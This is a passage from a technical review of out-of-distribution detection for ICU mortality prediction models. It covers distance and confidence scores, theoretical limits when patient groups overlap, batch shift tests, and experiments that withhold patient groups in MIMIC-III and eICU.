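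More disagreement can simply mean worse models. The Bayesian network's AUROC for mortality was only 62.8% in MIMIC-III and 61.1% in eICU, against about 84% to 85% for the ordinary network. The anchored ensemble came much closer, at 83.7% and 83.2%. The Bayesian network did comparatively well at detecting corrupted values, but Ulmer and colleagues suspect this was because it underfitted the data.

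### Distances inside the network

Before it calculates the logits, a network condenses the record into a list of internal features, h(x), in its second-to-last layer. Distance-based detectors compare these features with those of the training patients. The Mahalanobis distance score (MDS) uses the same kind of distance as PPCA, but measures it from the average survivor or the average patient who died, whichever is closer:

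f(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector for outcome c, and Σ is the covariance of the features among patients with the same outcome. This score doesn't depend directly on the predicted risk, so a patient can be far from both averages even when the model predicts a risk of death near zero.

Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMDS) is a version designed for near-OOD detection. It subtracts the distance from the average of all training patients, μ, using their overall covariance Σ₀:

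f(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c) − (h − μ)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ).

The subtraction is meant to cancel variation that has nothing to do with the classes. With only two outcomes it cancels nearly everything, as a short derivation shows. If a share π₁ of training patients died and π₀ survived, then

Σ₀ = Σ + π₀π₁(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ.

The two covariances therefore differ only along the line from the average survivor to the average patient who died. Once the features are rescaled so that Σ has equal variance in every direction, directions at right angles to that line contribute equally to both distances and cancel. Only the patient's position between the two outcomes remains, and predicted risk already measures nearly the same thing.

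For example, suppose two features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within each outcome. Patients who died average 2 units higher on the first feature and the same on the second, and 10% of patients died. One new patient matches the average survivor on both features. Another matches on the first but is 4 standard deviations from the average on the second. MDS gives them scores of 0 and 16, while RMDS gives both −0.03. RMDS keeps only one direction here but would keep up to 99 for an image classifier with 100 classes, so it can work on image classification and fail on mortality prediction. In the main results of the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, RMDS performed worse than MDS in 11 of the 12 combinations of near-OOD split and network.

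K-nearest neighbours (KNN) assumes no bell curve. It usually scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance from the new patient to the k-th closest training patient,

f(x) = ‖h(x)/‖h(x)‖ − h₍ₖ₎/‖h₍ₖ₎‖‖,

where h₍ₖ₎ is that patient's feature vector. KNN can therefore find a patient in a gap between clusters, but the scaling removes any sign that all the features are unusually large.

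Virtual-logit matching (ViM) finds the directions in which training patients' features vary most and measures the part of h(x) that lies outside them, r(x). Its score is

f(x) = α‖r(x)‖ − log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)),

where α puts the distance on the same scale as the logits. The last part is the energy score, so ViM partly ranks patients by predicted risk.

SHE, a score derived from a model of associative memory, compares a patient's feature vector h(x) with M_c, the average feature vector of training patients who have the same predicted outcome. The basic score is f(x) = −h(x)ᵀM_c, and a lower score means a more typical patient. When h(x)ᵀM_c is positive, doubling all the patient's features makes the patient look more typical, although an extreme record should look less typical. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe SHE as a distance to the stored patterns, and a distance wouldn't have this problem.

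All five detectors depend on the information the network retains. For MIMIC-III, the plain network that Ulmer and colleagues selected condensed 588 columns into a hidden layer of 30 units, trained to predict death. A difference in blood glucose between men and women could be lost at that step, and neither an accurate covariance nor a better choice of k would recover it.

### Confidence far from the data

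Confidence scores also fail for extreme records, for a different reason. Most of the networks in these studies use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the space of possible records into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the logits for a record x follow one linear formula, Vx + a.

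Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every record x, multiplying all its columns by a growing factor α pushes the predicted probability of one outcome towards 100%. As α grows, the record moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it eventually stays in one. There the logits are αVx + a, and the gap between them grows with α. The result requires that no region's V has two identical rows.

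A unit error in a single column can cause this. Suppose a model expects blood glucose in mmol/L, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, and calculates a patient's log-odds of death as −2.2 + 0.4g, where g is the patient's glucose in standard deviations above the mean. At a glucose of 8, the predicted risk is 10%. If the software sends the same reading in mg/dL, 8 becomes 144 and g becomes about 45. The predicted probability of survival is then about one in eight million, so the patient appears more typical by maximum softmax score than almost any real patient.

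Temperature scaling doesn't fix this. With T = 10, the corrupted record's predicted risk drops to 83%, but the patient who was at 10% moves to about 44%, so the corrupted record still looks more typical. Hein and colleagues make the same objection to ODIN, whose first step moves the input towards even higher confidence. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units each respond only near a particular point and which give all outcomes nearly equal probability far from the data.

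*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to groups of networks and to inputs in which a single column grows. It showed that maximum softmax probability, entropy, prediction variance and mutual information all approach fixed values as the column grows. The proof requires every logit to respond to every column in the final region.

A fixed score can still be high. If the predicted probability of death approaches 0 in three of five networks and 1 in the other two, mutual information settles at 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69, and the ensemble would flag the patient. The ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake, and Ulmer and Cinà don't determine how the final score depends on the members' diversity. Their argument also doesn't cover categorical columns, whose values can't grow without limit.

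Neither proof is very informative about near-OOD patients. If a model was trained on women, a man whose measurements lie in the same ranges as theirs is not far from the training data in any direction. Overconfidence can explain why confidence scores miss corrupted values and some records from other databases, but for near-OOD patients the scores' dependence on predicted risk is probably the bigger problem.

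### Transformers and extreme activations

The choice of network can reduce overconfidence. The FT-Transformer turns each column into a vector and uses attention to combine columns differently for each patient. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV and treated eICU patients as OOD. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 13.4% with a plain network and 66.1% with the FT-Transformer. They attribute the change to attention. Another likely cause is that the FT-Transformer rescales its features to a standard size before the last layer, which stops the logits from growing without limit.

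In a two-dimensional example, the transformer's confidence still rose in some directions away from the training data. Using a transformer also made little difference on the near-OOD splits by age and ethnicity, where detection by maximum softmax probability stayed within about four points of chance.

Another remedy leaves the network alone and corrects the score. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, start from a simple fact: if the last layer is linear, the model can approach complete certainty only if at least one internal feature grows without limit. They therefore add a penalty for unusually large features:

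f_new(x) = f(x) + λ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖.

The threshold τ is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of feature values among in-distribution validation patients. If τ is 4.4, a patient with features of 1.2, 3.0 and 4.1 gets no penalty. A patient with features of 1.2, 7.4 and 8.4 exceeds τ by 0, 3 and 4, and the penalty is the length of that vector, 5. The weight λ is the average size of the original score divided by the average penalty among validation patients. Since few of those patients have any penalty, λ is usually large. With an average score of 0.1 and an average penalty of 0.005, λ would be 20, and the second patient's score would rise by 100. That increase would override a maximum softmax score, which can't exceed 0.5.

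The correction raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability by an average of 45.6% on five tables in which one column was multiplied by a constant, and by 41.1% when eICU and MIMIC-IV served as OOD data for each other. The tests on tables didn't include demographic or admission splits. The correction would probably help little on those splits, because a patient without extreme features keeps the original score, which still depends on predicted risk.

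### Recent methods

A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a prediction model that, like the DUE detector, roughly preserves the distances between patients and is less certain about patients further from the training data.

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, compared SNGP with an ensemble on the MIMIC-III mortality task. Both used transformers that read a patient's measurements one by one, and they predicted death about equally well (AUROCs of 85.5% and 85.8%). The researchers created OOD patients by replacing some measurements with random numbers or with real measurements from other patients. They set each detector's threshold to flag 30% of ordinary test patients.

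SNGP missed 0.6% of the patients with random numbers, and the ensemble missed 1.6%. For patients with swapped measurements, SNGP missed 22.3% and the ensemble 33.7%, while random flagging would miss 70%. The swapped records are a better test because each measurement is realistic and only the combination is strange, but Lindenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these combinations might never occur in a real patient. They didn't test demographic or admission splits, where the combinations come from real patients. They also note that standard attention doesn't preserve distances, so a transformer loses part of SNGP's guarantee.

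OutPro, the method introduced in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, tries to ignore differences that don't matter for the prediction. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and examines the rules in the trees. Take the rule "age over 70 and lactate over 4". OutPro drops the lactate condition and checks whether the newly included patients have different outcomes. If they do, lactate gets a high priority. The same relaxed rules select K training patients who are comparable to the new one, and the score is the average distance to them on the selected variables S:

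f(x) = (1/K) Σ D_S(x, z).

On 61 regression tables, versions of OutPro ranked highest when the artificial out-of-distribution records had unusual combinations of values or values outside the observed range. Older detectors that use only the input features did better when the artificial records distorted the tails of individual columns. The test somewhat favoured OutPro because it altered only the 10% of variables that best predicted the outcome.

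OutPro has also scored 6,142 real patients with one type of oesophageal cancer. Patients in the held-out groups had deeply invasive tumours, cancer in the lymph nodes and at least a given number of nodes removed. Their scores were less unusual as that minimum number rose. However, the data included the tumour stage and node counts that defined these groups, much as if sex were left in the record when men were withheld. There were no tests on ICU patients split by demographics or admission. OutPro might justifiably get a low AUROC on such a split if, for example, men differed from women only in variables that the prediction model doesn't use.

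Tabular foundation models need a different approach because their weights aren't trained on the hospital's data. A model such as TabPFN is trained in advance on many other tables. It then uses the hospital's labelled patients' data as "context" to predict a new patient's outcome. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for these models called context-calibrated detection.

CCD leaves one group at a time out of the context and scores its members using the rest. This shows how familiar classes look when they come from a new group. CCD compares a new record's confidence and three distances with these reference scores, then combines them into

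f(x) = (v + a·u)/(1 + a),

where v is the combined distance, u is the confidence score and a is the share of left-out records that the model still classifies with more than 90% confidence. When confidence breaks down on new groups, CCD gives it less weight. Distances that systematically rate new groups as stranger, or less strange, than familiar ones also count for less.

On 14 tables, CCD had an average AUROC of 81.8%, against 74.4% for a tuned nearest-neighbour score and 56.6% for maximum softmax probability. These tests measured detection of classes absent from the context, such as a new product category. CCD is designed to accept familiar classes from new groups, such as a new seller. If the context for mortality prediction contained only women, CCD would accept men because they have the same two possible outcomes, whereas a near-OOD detector should flag them. The tests included no demographic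 or admission splits.

One measurement by Wu and colleagues is relevant to near-OOD detection. They calculated how often a record from a new group scores higher than one from a familiar group, which is the AUROC for detecting the new group. On six tasks, the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score was about 14 points away from 50%. New groups can therefore score differently from familiar ones in tabular data even when the classes stay the same, though these groups weren't intensive-care patients. A hospital could adapt the procedure by leaving out one ward at a time and checking how its patients score. But calibrating the detector as CCD does would suppress the signal that near-OOD detection needs.

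## What theory allows when patient groups overlap

A better design can fix some failures of particular detectors, such as a badly fitted flow or a hidden layer that discards blood glucose, but no design can remove the overlap between two groups of patients. If many women have records just like a certain man's, a detector that flags him must flag them too.

### A ceiling for every detector

Suppose a rule flags everyone whose average blood glucose is above 10 mmol/L, which catches 30% of the men and wrongly flags 20% of the women. The gap is 10 percentage points. The total variation distance (TV) between men and women is the largest gap that any rule could achieve, however complicated, using every column of the record. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if no record could come from both. With p for the women's distribution, q for the men's and A for the set of records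 that a rule flags,

TV = max over A of [q(A) − p(A)] = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx.

This also limits the AUROC. When a detector wrongly flags a share u of the women, it catches at most a share u + TV of the men, and never more than all of them. The AUROC is the average share of men caught as u runs from 0 to 1, so

AUROC ≤ ∫ min(u + TV, 1) du = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same bound for telling AI-written text from human text. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 40% into 60%, so AUROC also has a minimum, ½ − TV + TV²/2. FPR95 has a minimum too, because catching 95% of the men means wrongly flagging at least 95% − TV of the women.

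| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.9% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 59.5% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 68.0% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 87.5% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 99.5% | 5% |

The bound also gives a minimum TV for any observed AUROC. PPCA's AUROC of 75.1% on the cardiovascular-unit split implies a TV of at least 0.29, ignoring sampling error. A low AUROC doesn't show how much the groups differ, because they may be nearly identical or the detector may be measuring the wrong thing. Researchers can find out which by training an ordinary classifier on labelled records from both groups. If it separated men from women with an AUROC of 75% where a detector reached 53%, the problem would be the detector. If the classifier reached only 55%, even with plenty of data, overlap would be the more likely explanation.

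A post-hoc detector can't outperform the best possible detector that uses the raw records. A network gives identical records identical internal features, so the total variation (TV) distance between the patient groups never increases from one layer to the next.

### The best possible score

To catch as many men as possible for each woman wrongly flagged, a detector should rank patients by the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x), which measures how common a record is among men relative to women, and flag the highest-ranked first. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD patients at any given rate of false alarms. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the resulting ROC curve, which plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged, as the best any predictor can achieve.

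Chakraborty and colleagues call the AUROC ceiling tight because the likelihood ratio attains it. In general, though, the likelihood ratio attains the largest gap, TV, only at the threshold where q(x) = p(x). The gap is smaller at other thresholds, so the AUROC falls below the ceiling. The likelihood ratio does reach the ceiling for two overlapping flat distributions, but not for two bell curves.

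A hospital that trained its model only on women can estimate p, the density of its training patients, but not q, the density of the out-of-distribution (OOD) patients, who here are men. A density-based detector therefore ranks patients by 1/p(x). This matches the likelihood-ratio ranking only if q is constant, which would require men to be spread evenly over all the records in question, an implausible assumption.

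"Evenly" also depends on how the developer represents the data. Suppose the developer replaces each glucose reading with its percentile among the training women. Every percentile is equally common among these women, so a perfect density model of this one column gives all patients the same score, although the patients haven't changed. The likelihood ratio stays the same because the conversion rescales p and q by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use such changes of variables to argue that detection by density rests on strong hidden assumptions, even with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the fault lies in the fitted model, is therefore incomplete.

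### Three examples with bell curves

In a simple example, patients' features are independent and, in the training population, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector uses this exact distribution, so none of its errors come from poor fit. It scores each patient by the squared distance from the average training patient, which ranks patients exactly as the negative log-likelihood does.

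(a) There is one feature, and OOD patients average 0.5 standard deviations higher on it. The likelihood ratio rises with the feature, so the best score is the feature itself. The difference between a random OOD patient and a random ID patient has mean 0.5 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(0.5/√2) = Φ(0.354), or 63.8%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. TV is 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197, which gives an AUROC ceiling of 67.8%. Even the best score has an FPR95 of 87%. The squared distance has an AUROC of only 53.8% because it also gives high scores to unusually low values.

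(b) The OOD patients have the same shift, but in only one of 50 features. Someone who knew which feature it was could ignore the rest and still get an AUROC of 63.8%. The squared distance sums over all 50 features, so it averages 50 among ID patients and 50.25 among OOD patients, with a standard deviation of about 10 in each group. Its AUROC is roughly Φ(0.25/√201), or 50.7%. A study would need about 14,000 patients in each group to put that result two standard errors above chance.

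(c) The OOD patients have the same mean as the training patients but a variance of 0.8 in each of the 50 features, so each standard deviation is only 11% smaller. Their squared distance from that mean averages 40, with a standard deviation of 8, compared with 50 and 10 for ID patients. The AUROC is about Φ(−10/√164) = Φ(−0.78), or 22%.

| Example | TV | Ceiling | Likelihood ratio | Squared distance |
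|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One feature, mean shifted | 0.20 | 68% | 64% | 54% |
| (b) One of 50 features, mean shifted | 0.20 | 68% | 64% | 51% |
| (c) 50 features, variance reduced | 0.42 | 83% | 78% | 22% |

The groups in (c) are the easiest to tell apart but get the worst result. Their likelihood ratio falls as the squared distance grows, so the best detector uses the same score with its sign reversed. The typicality score, which also flags unusually high likelihoods, would get somewhat above 60%. It recovers part of the signal without knowing the OOD group, but it can't distinguish OOD patients whose values are unusually close to average from patients in the training population whose values are naturally extreme.

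Many small shifts are much easier to detect than one. If all 50 means in (b) moved by 0.5, the squared distance would reach about 78% and the likelihood ratio over 99%. But ICU tables contain nearly duplicate columns, which provide far less information than the same number of independent columns.

### Why scores fall below chance

The average negative log-likelihood of an OOD group under a perfect model of the training data splits into two parts:

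E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

The KL divergence measures how much the OOD group differs from the training population, and a novelty score should reflect it. The entropy, H(q), measures how varied the OOD group is, which is unrelated to novelty. ID patients have an average score of H(p), so an OOD group scores lower on average whenever its entropy is below H(p) by more than the KL divergence. In example (c), the entropy is 5.58 lower and the divergence is only 0.58, so the OOD patients score 5 lower on average. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the same pattern for images that are "simpler" than an image model's training set.

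A varied training population makes this more likely. Suppose the training data come from many hospitals. In each of the 50 features, the hospitals' averages have a variance of 0.2 and patients within a hospital have a variance of 0.8, so the pooled patients have a variance of 1. A new hospital whose averages match the overall averages then starts to use the model. Its patients have a variance of only 0.8 because they all come from one hospital. They therefore match the group in (c), for which the AUROC is 22%.

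If the new hospital's averages instead differed from the overall averages by 0.45 standard deviations in every feature, its patients' squared distances would average 50, the same as for training patients, and the AUROC would be about 50%. But someone who knew the direction of those differences could separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 99%. So a chance-level AUROC from a detector is weak evidence that two groups are alike.

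Swapping the training and test groups reverses the result. A detector trained on the narrower group in (c) and tested on the wider one has an AUROC of 78%. If a study trains on a broad group, tests on a narrow one and finds an AUROC below 50%, repeating the experiment with the groups swapped would be an easy way to check this explanation.

Inputs that look less like the training data can be harder to detect for another reason. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods on images containing foreign objects or markings, such as ink on photographs of skin lesions. With a classifier trained on reddish lesions, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like a lesion. They attribute this to colour differences lying in directions where the network's features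 already vary a lot, because the Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight. Projecting them out of the features reduced the effect for several methods.

### When a detector can learn at all

In the examples, the detector used the exact training distribution and still missed most of what the likelihood ratio could find. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when more training data would close that gap. They consider a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD groups. An algorithm learns a score from ID records alone. Detection is learnable if, as the number of records grows, the gap between this score's AUROC and the best available AUROC shrinks to zero at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. The best available AUROC may be modest; if the collection contained only example (a), success would mean approaching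 64%.

Example (a) shows why overlap usually makes this impossible. Suppose the hospital may later receive one of two groups. Average glucose is half a standard deviation above the women's in the first group and half a standard deviation below it in the second. The best score for the first group is glucose, and the best for the second is minus glucose. Each gets 64% on its own group and 36% on the other. The women's records are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must use the same score whichever group arrives.

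A score's average AUROC over the two groups equals its AUROC against an even mixture of them. The likelihood ratio for that mixture rises with distance from the women's average in either direction, so the squared distance has the highest possible average AUROC, 53.8%. More women's records wouldn't raise that maximum. Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition: a single score must be able to do as well against any mixture of possible OOD groups as separate scores do against each group. If the collection contains every possible pair of groups, the condition fails whenever the algorithm can choose between two scores that rank some pair of records differently.

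Fang and colleagues prove that even when no record could come from both groups, detection is not learnable for standard neural networks unless the number of possible records is finite. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Their results showing that detection can be learned require restrictions on the groups, and their practical example is images with clearly different content and style. They define out-of-distribution data as belonging to unseen classes, but the AUROC depends only on the records, so those results also apply to withheld patient groups.

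Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, a developer can say in advance how many records are enough for a given error rate. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of records it needs depends on the groups. A group's support is roughly the set of records it can produce.

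| Assumption about the two supports | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the ID or the OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on size |
| They don't overlap, and the ID support is convex | No, with two or more features | No |
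| As in the previous row, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

When a known minimum distance separates the groups, their algorithm accepts only records that no OOD group consistent with the data could have produced. In practice, it accepts everyone within that distance of some training patient and flags everyone else. This partly justifies using nearest-neighbour detectors for far-OOD patients. It doesn't help when the groups are men and women, because no minimum distance separates them.

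Every row of the table assumes that the supports don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detection can be learnable with overlap under their definitions, in which the algorithm is given the share of future patients who will be OOD. But "learnable" then means only that the error rate approaches the lowest possible one. If one admission in 20 is a man and his glucose follows example (a), the rule with the fewest errors flags only patients whose glucose is more than 6.1 standard deviations above the women's average. This rule flags practically nobody, but it is right 95% of the time because 19 in 20 patients are women.

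### Groups with no atypical members

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) raise a more direct objection in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, arguing that detectors that examine one patient at a time can't find what they call a subgroup shift. For example, a model trained on people of all ages may then be used mostly on the elderly. Its accuracy can change even though no single patient is unlike the training data.

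They tested this with ODIN and handwritten digits. In one experiment, they trained the classifier on every digit except five and used fives as the OOD group. The AUROC was 96%, and a threshold that flagged 5% of ID images caught 80% of the fives. In the other, they trained the classifier on all ten digits and again used only fives as the OOD group. The AUROC fell to 44%, and the share of fives caught fell to 4%, about the same as with random flagging.

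Overlap can't explain the second result. If a group makes up a share w of the training data, the best possible AUROC for detecting it is 1 − w/2, because a fraction w of the in-distribution patients also belong to the group, and no detector can do better than chance at telling group members apart from them. Fives make up about a tenth of the digits, so the limit is about 95%. Flagging every image that the classifier labelled a five could have come close to this limit, since the classifier was 98% accurate. ODIN failed because it had no information about which digit to detect.

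A withheld group of patients falls somewhere between the two experiments. When men are withheld from the training data, most of their records may still resemble records in it. Such a man isn't atypical, as Koch and colleagues say, but his record can still contain information about his group. In example (a), an ID patient could have any of the OOD values, yet the likelihood ratio still reaches 64%. The information is weak, and using it requires knowledge of the OOD group.

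### What a batch of patients can reveal

A shift that is hard to detect in one patient is easier to detect in the average of many. In example (a), OOD patients average 0.5 standard deviations above the training mean. The average of 50 such patients has a standard error of 1/√50 = 0.141 standard deviations, so the shift equals 0.5/0.141 = 3.5 standard errors. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect it about 97% of the time. If a detector scored batches instead of single patients, its AUROC would rise from 64% for one patient to 87% for batches of ten and 99% for batches of fifty. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the general rule that the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the number of patients needed.

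This calculation assumes that the hospital knows which feature to check and in which direction. If the shift could be in any of 50 features, as in (b), a test on the distance between the batch average and the training average would detect it about a third of the time with 50 patients and about 98% of the time with 200. Testing a batch also solves the problem in (c). The squared distances of 50 such patients average 40, seven standard errors below the training average of 50, so a two-sided test would almost always detect the difference.

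The batch must also consist mostly of the new group. If men make up one admission in 20 and the rest are women, the shift in the average is 0.025 instead of 0.5. Reaching 3.5 standard errors then takes 20,000 patients.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tried batch tests on 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They had trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease, and its sensitivity for cases that need referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could change how well the model works. To simulate such a change, they drew one sample from the whole dataset and another from a single subgroup, then tested whether the two samples came from the same population.

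The most successful of their three methods trains a second classifier to tell the two populations apart. It then compares the classifier's average output on new images from each. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, it repeatedly shuffles the images between the two samples. The method needs images from the new population but no diagnoses. With 1,000 training images and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected the following shares of shifts:

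| Subgroup in the new sample | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other diseases present | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A single ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Lowest acceptable image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| One sex | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The test for sex did no better than its false-alarm rate, but with 30,000 training images it detected 79% of the shifts from 500 test images. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used the full training set and detected a shift to women 58% of the time from 50 images and every time from 500. So most of the data went into teaching the classifier to distinguish the sexes, and after that a fairly small batch was often enough to detect a shift. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex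 from these photographs, so this is a hard case, and ICU measurements could be easier or harder.

Shifts towards common groups were harder to detect. Latin American patients supplied 69% of the training images, and only the classifier-based test detected a shift to these patients alone. Its detection was nearly perfect after training on 2,000 images. By the formula above, even an ideal detector of single images could not exceed an AUROC of about 65% for this group, compared with about 97% for Asian patients, who supplied 6% of the training images.

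One of the weaker methods is closer to what a hospital could set up on the first day, because it compares the grading model's outputs between the two samples and needs no training images from the new population. It worked well for patients with other eye diseases, which probably affect the predicted grade, but not for groups defined by sex or for Latin American patients. Like a confidence score, it can only detect a group if the prediction model's outputs differ for that group.

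Hospitals can apply the same idea to health records with statistical control charts, which *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends for monitoring clinical AI. A control chart plots a summary, such as the average of a measurement, over successive patients and raises an alarm when the summary leaves its normal range. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical models, advises tracking both the inputs and the predicted risks within subgroups, because a stable overall average can hide a change in one subgroup. In the earlier confidence-score example, the slightly sicker group's log-odds of death averaged 0.3 higher. A chart of average log-odds would need a batch of about 310 of these patients for that difference to reach 3.5 standard errors. The alarm might only mean that the patients are sicker, and Koch and colleagues stress that a shift in the population doesn't necessarily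 make the model less accurate.

An alarm doesn't show which predictions to distrust. But by then the hospital has records from the new population, which the original detector lacked. A classifier trained to separate new records from old ones estimates the likelihood ratio, so the hospital could use it to score individual patients. In example (b), this could raise the AUROC from 51% to at most 64%.

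## Early experiments with withheld patient groups

In the first experiments on withheld groups, the detectors had no records from the new population to learn from. Most later work follows the design of a study by Ulmer and colleagues. Image researchers often take their out-of-distribution (OOD) data from a dataset with different classes, such as clothing for a model trained on digits. Ulmer and colleagues withheld groups of patients instead, because they thought using different classes made little sense for mortality prediction, where a third outcome besides survival and death is very unlikely.

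### The groups and the detectors

Their filters left 21,139 stays by 18,094 adults in MIMIC-III, and 13.2% of those stays ended in death. They repeated the experiments on the 38,072 stays from eICU. They used 70% of the stays in each database for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

They trained eight prediction models on the 588 columns: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, a recalibrated copy of it, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble. They computed novelty scores from maximum softmax probability and entropy for the first three models, and from entropy, standard deviation and mutual information for the other five. They also used two density-based detectors, PPCA and an autoencoder, which each compressed a record to 15 numbers. Maximum softmax probability and entropy give the same ranking, so the selection is narrower than it looks.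 It also includes no distance-based detectors.

Medical professionals helped choose the groups. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) had used the same 21,139 stays earlier that year and published each group's size and death rate. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming 70% of the remaining stays go into training.

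| Withheld from MIMIC-III | Stays withheld | Died in hospital | Stays left for training | Deaths left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,510 | 13.5% | 8,140 | 1,060 |
| Men | 11,629 | 13.0% | 6,660 | 900 |
| White patients | 15,043 | 12.9% | 4,270 | 600 |
| Black patients | 2,016 | 9.2% | 13,390 | 1,830 |
| Elective admissions | 2,840 | 3.4% | 12,810 | 1,900 |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 18,299 | 14.8% | 1,990 | 70 |
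| Acute renal failure | 4,275 | 21.7% | 11,800 | 1,310 |
| Epilepsy or convulsions | 965 | 15.3% | 14,120 | 1,850 |
| Hypertension with complications | 2,274 | 15.1% | 13,210 | 1,720 |
| Thyroid disorders | 1,729 | 13.5% | 13,590 | 1,790 |

Meijerink and colleagues also withheld Asian patients, Hispanic patients and patients with pancreatic disorders. Ulmer and colleagues withheld newborns instead of these three groups.

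### Only newborns stood out

Newborns were the only group the detectors could distinguish from ordinary test patients. Ulmer and colleagues judged that all the models, including PPCA and the autoencoder, failed on every other group in both databases. The density-based detectors failed less badly than the others, most clearly on elective admissions. On emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, the models were barely better than guessing.

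The newborn results are weak evidence that detection works. The cohort includes only adults (the elective and emergency stays in the table already add up to 21,139), so newborns didn't have to be withheld. A newborn's heart normally beats 120 to 160 times a minute, and a newborn can't give the spoken answers that the adult Glasgow coma scale rates. By most standards, newborns are a far-OOD group, even though they come from the same hospital. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't find enough newborns in eICU to repeat the test.

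Researchers still use newborns this way. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version with 5,357 newborn admissions and 44 columns, including age. Age alone would separate newborns from adults almost perfectly. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also uses a 44-column version of this test, and its ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 70.1% with maximum softmax probability and 75.2% with mutual information. If the table is the same one, a rule based only on age would have done much better than the ensemble. The variance of the predictions was on average 2.7 times as high for newborns as for other patients, the largest ratio of any score tested, but its AUROC was only 75.0% because the two groups' values still overlapped substantially.

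### A more hopeful result on the same stays

Meijerink and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion. They compared a VAE with an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of logistic regressions, using 714 columns from 17 variables. The VAE's AUROC was above 50% for all 13 withheld groups. The other methods scored close to 50% on most groups and gave elective patients *lower* uncertainty than ordinary test patients. The VAE did better on groups defined by sex, ethnicity or type of admission, but the methods performed about equally well on groups defined by a diagnosis.

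If each of the 13 results had an even chance of being above 50%, all 13 would be above it about once in 8,000 tries. The groups overlap, so the results aren't independent and the true odds are less extreme, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the sexes differed only in how varied their records are, one of the two results for sex would be above 50% and the other below it. Both were above 50%, so the VAE probably detected some real unfamiliarity, however slight.

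The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions, because an AUROC slightly above 50% can be a real effect and still be useless for flagging patients. The detectors also differed in that the VAE encoded each record as 500 numbers and the autoencoder as 15, so the VAE compressed the record far less and may have responded to different details.

Meijerink and colleagues also checked whether the mortality model's predictions were less reliable for patients with high VAE scores. When they removed the patients with the highest scores, the model's AUROC on the remaining patients fell slightly. They attribute this to some extremely sick patients whose records are unusual but who are easy to classify. A hospital that withheld predictions for the highest-scoring patients would therefore lose some of its most accurate predictions.

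### What the Welch test measures

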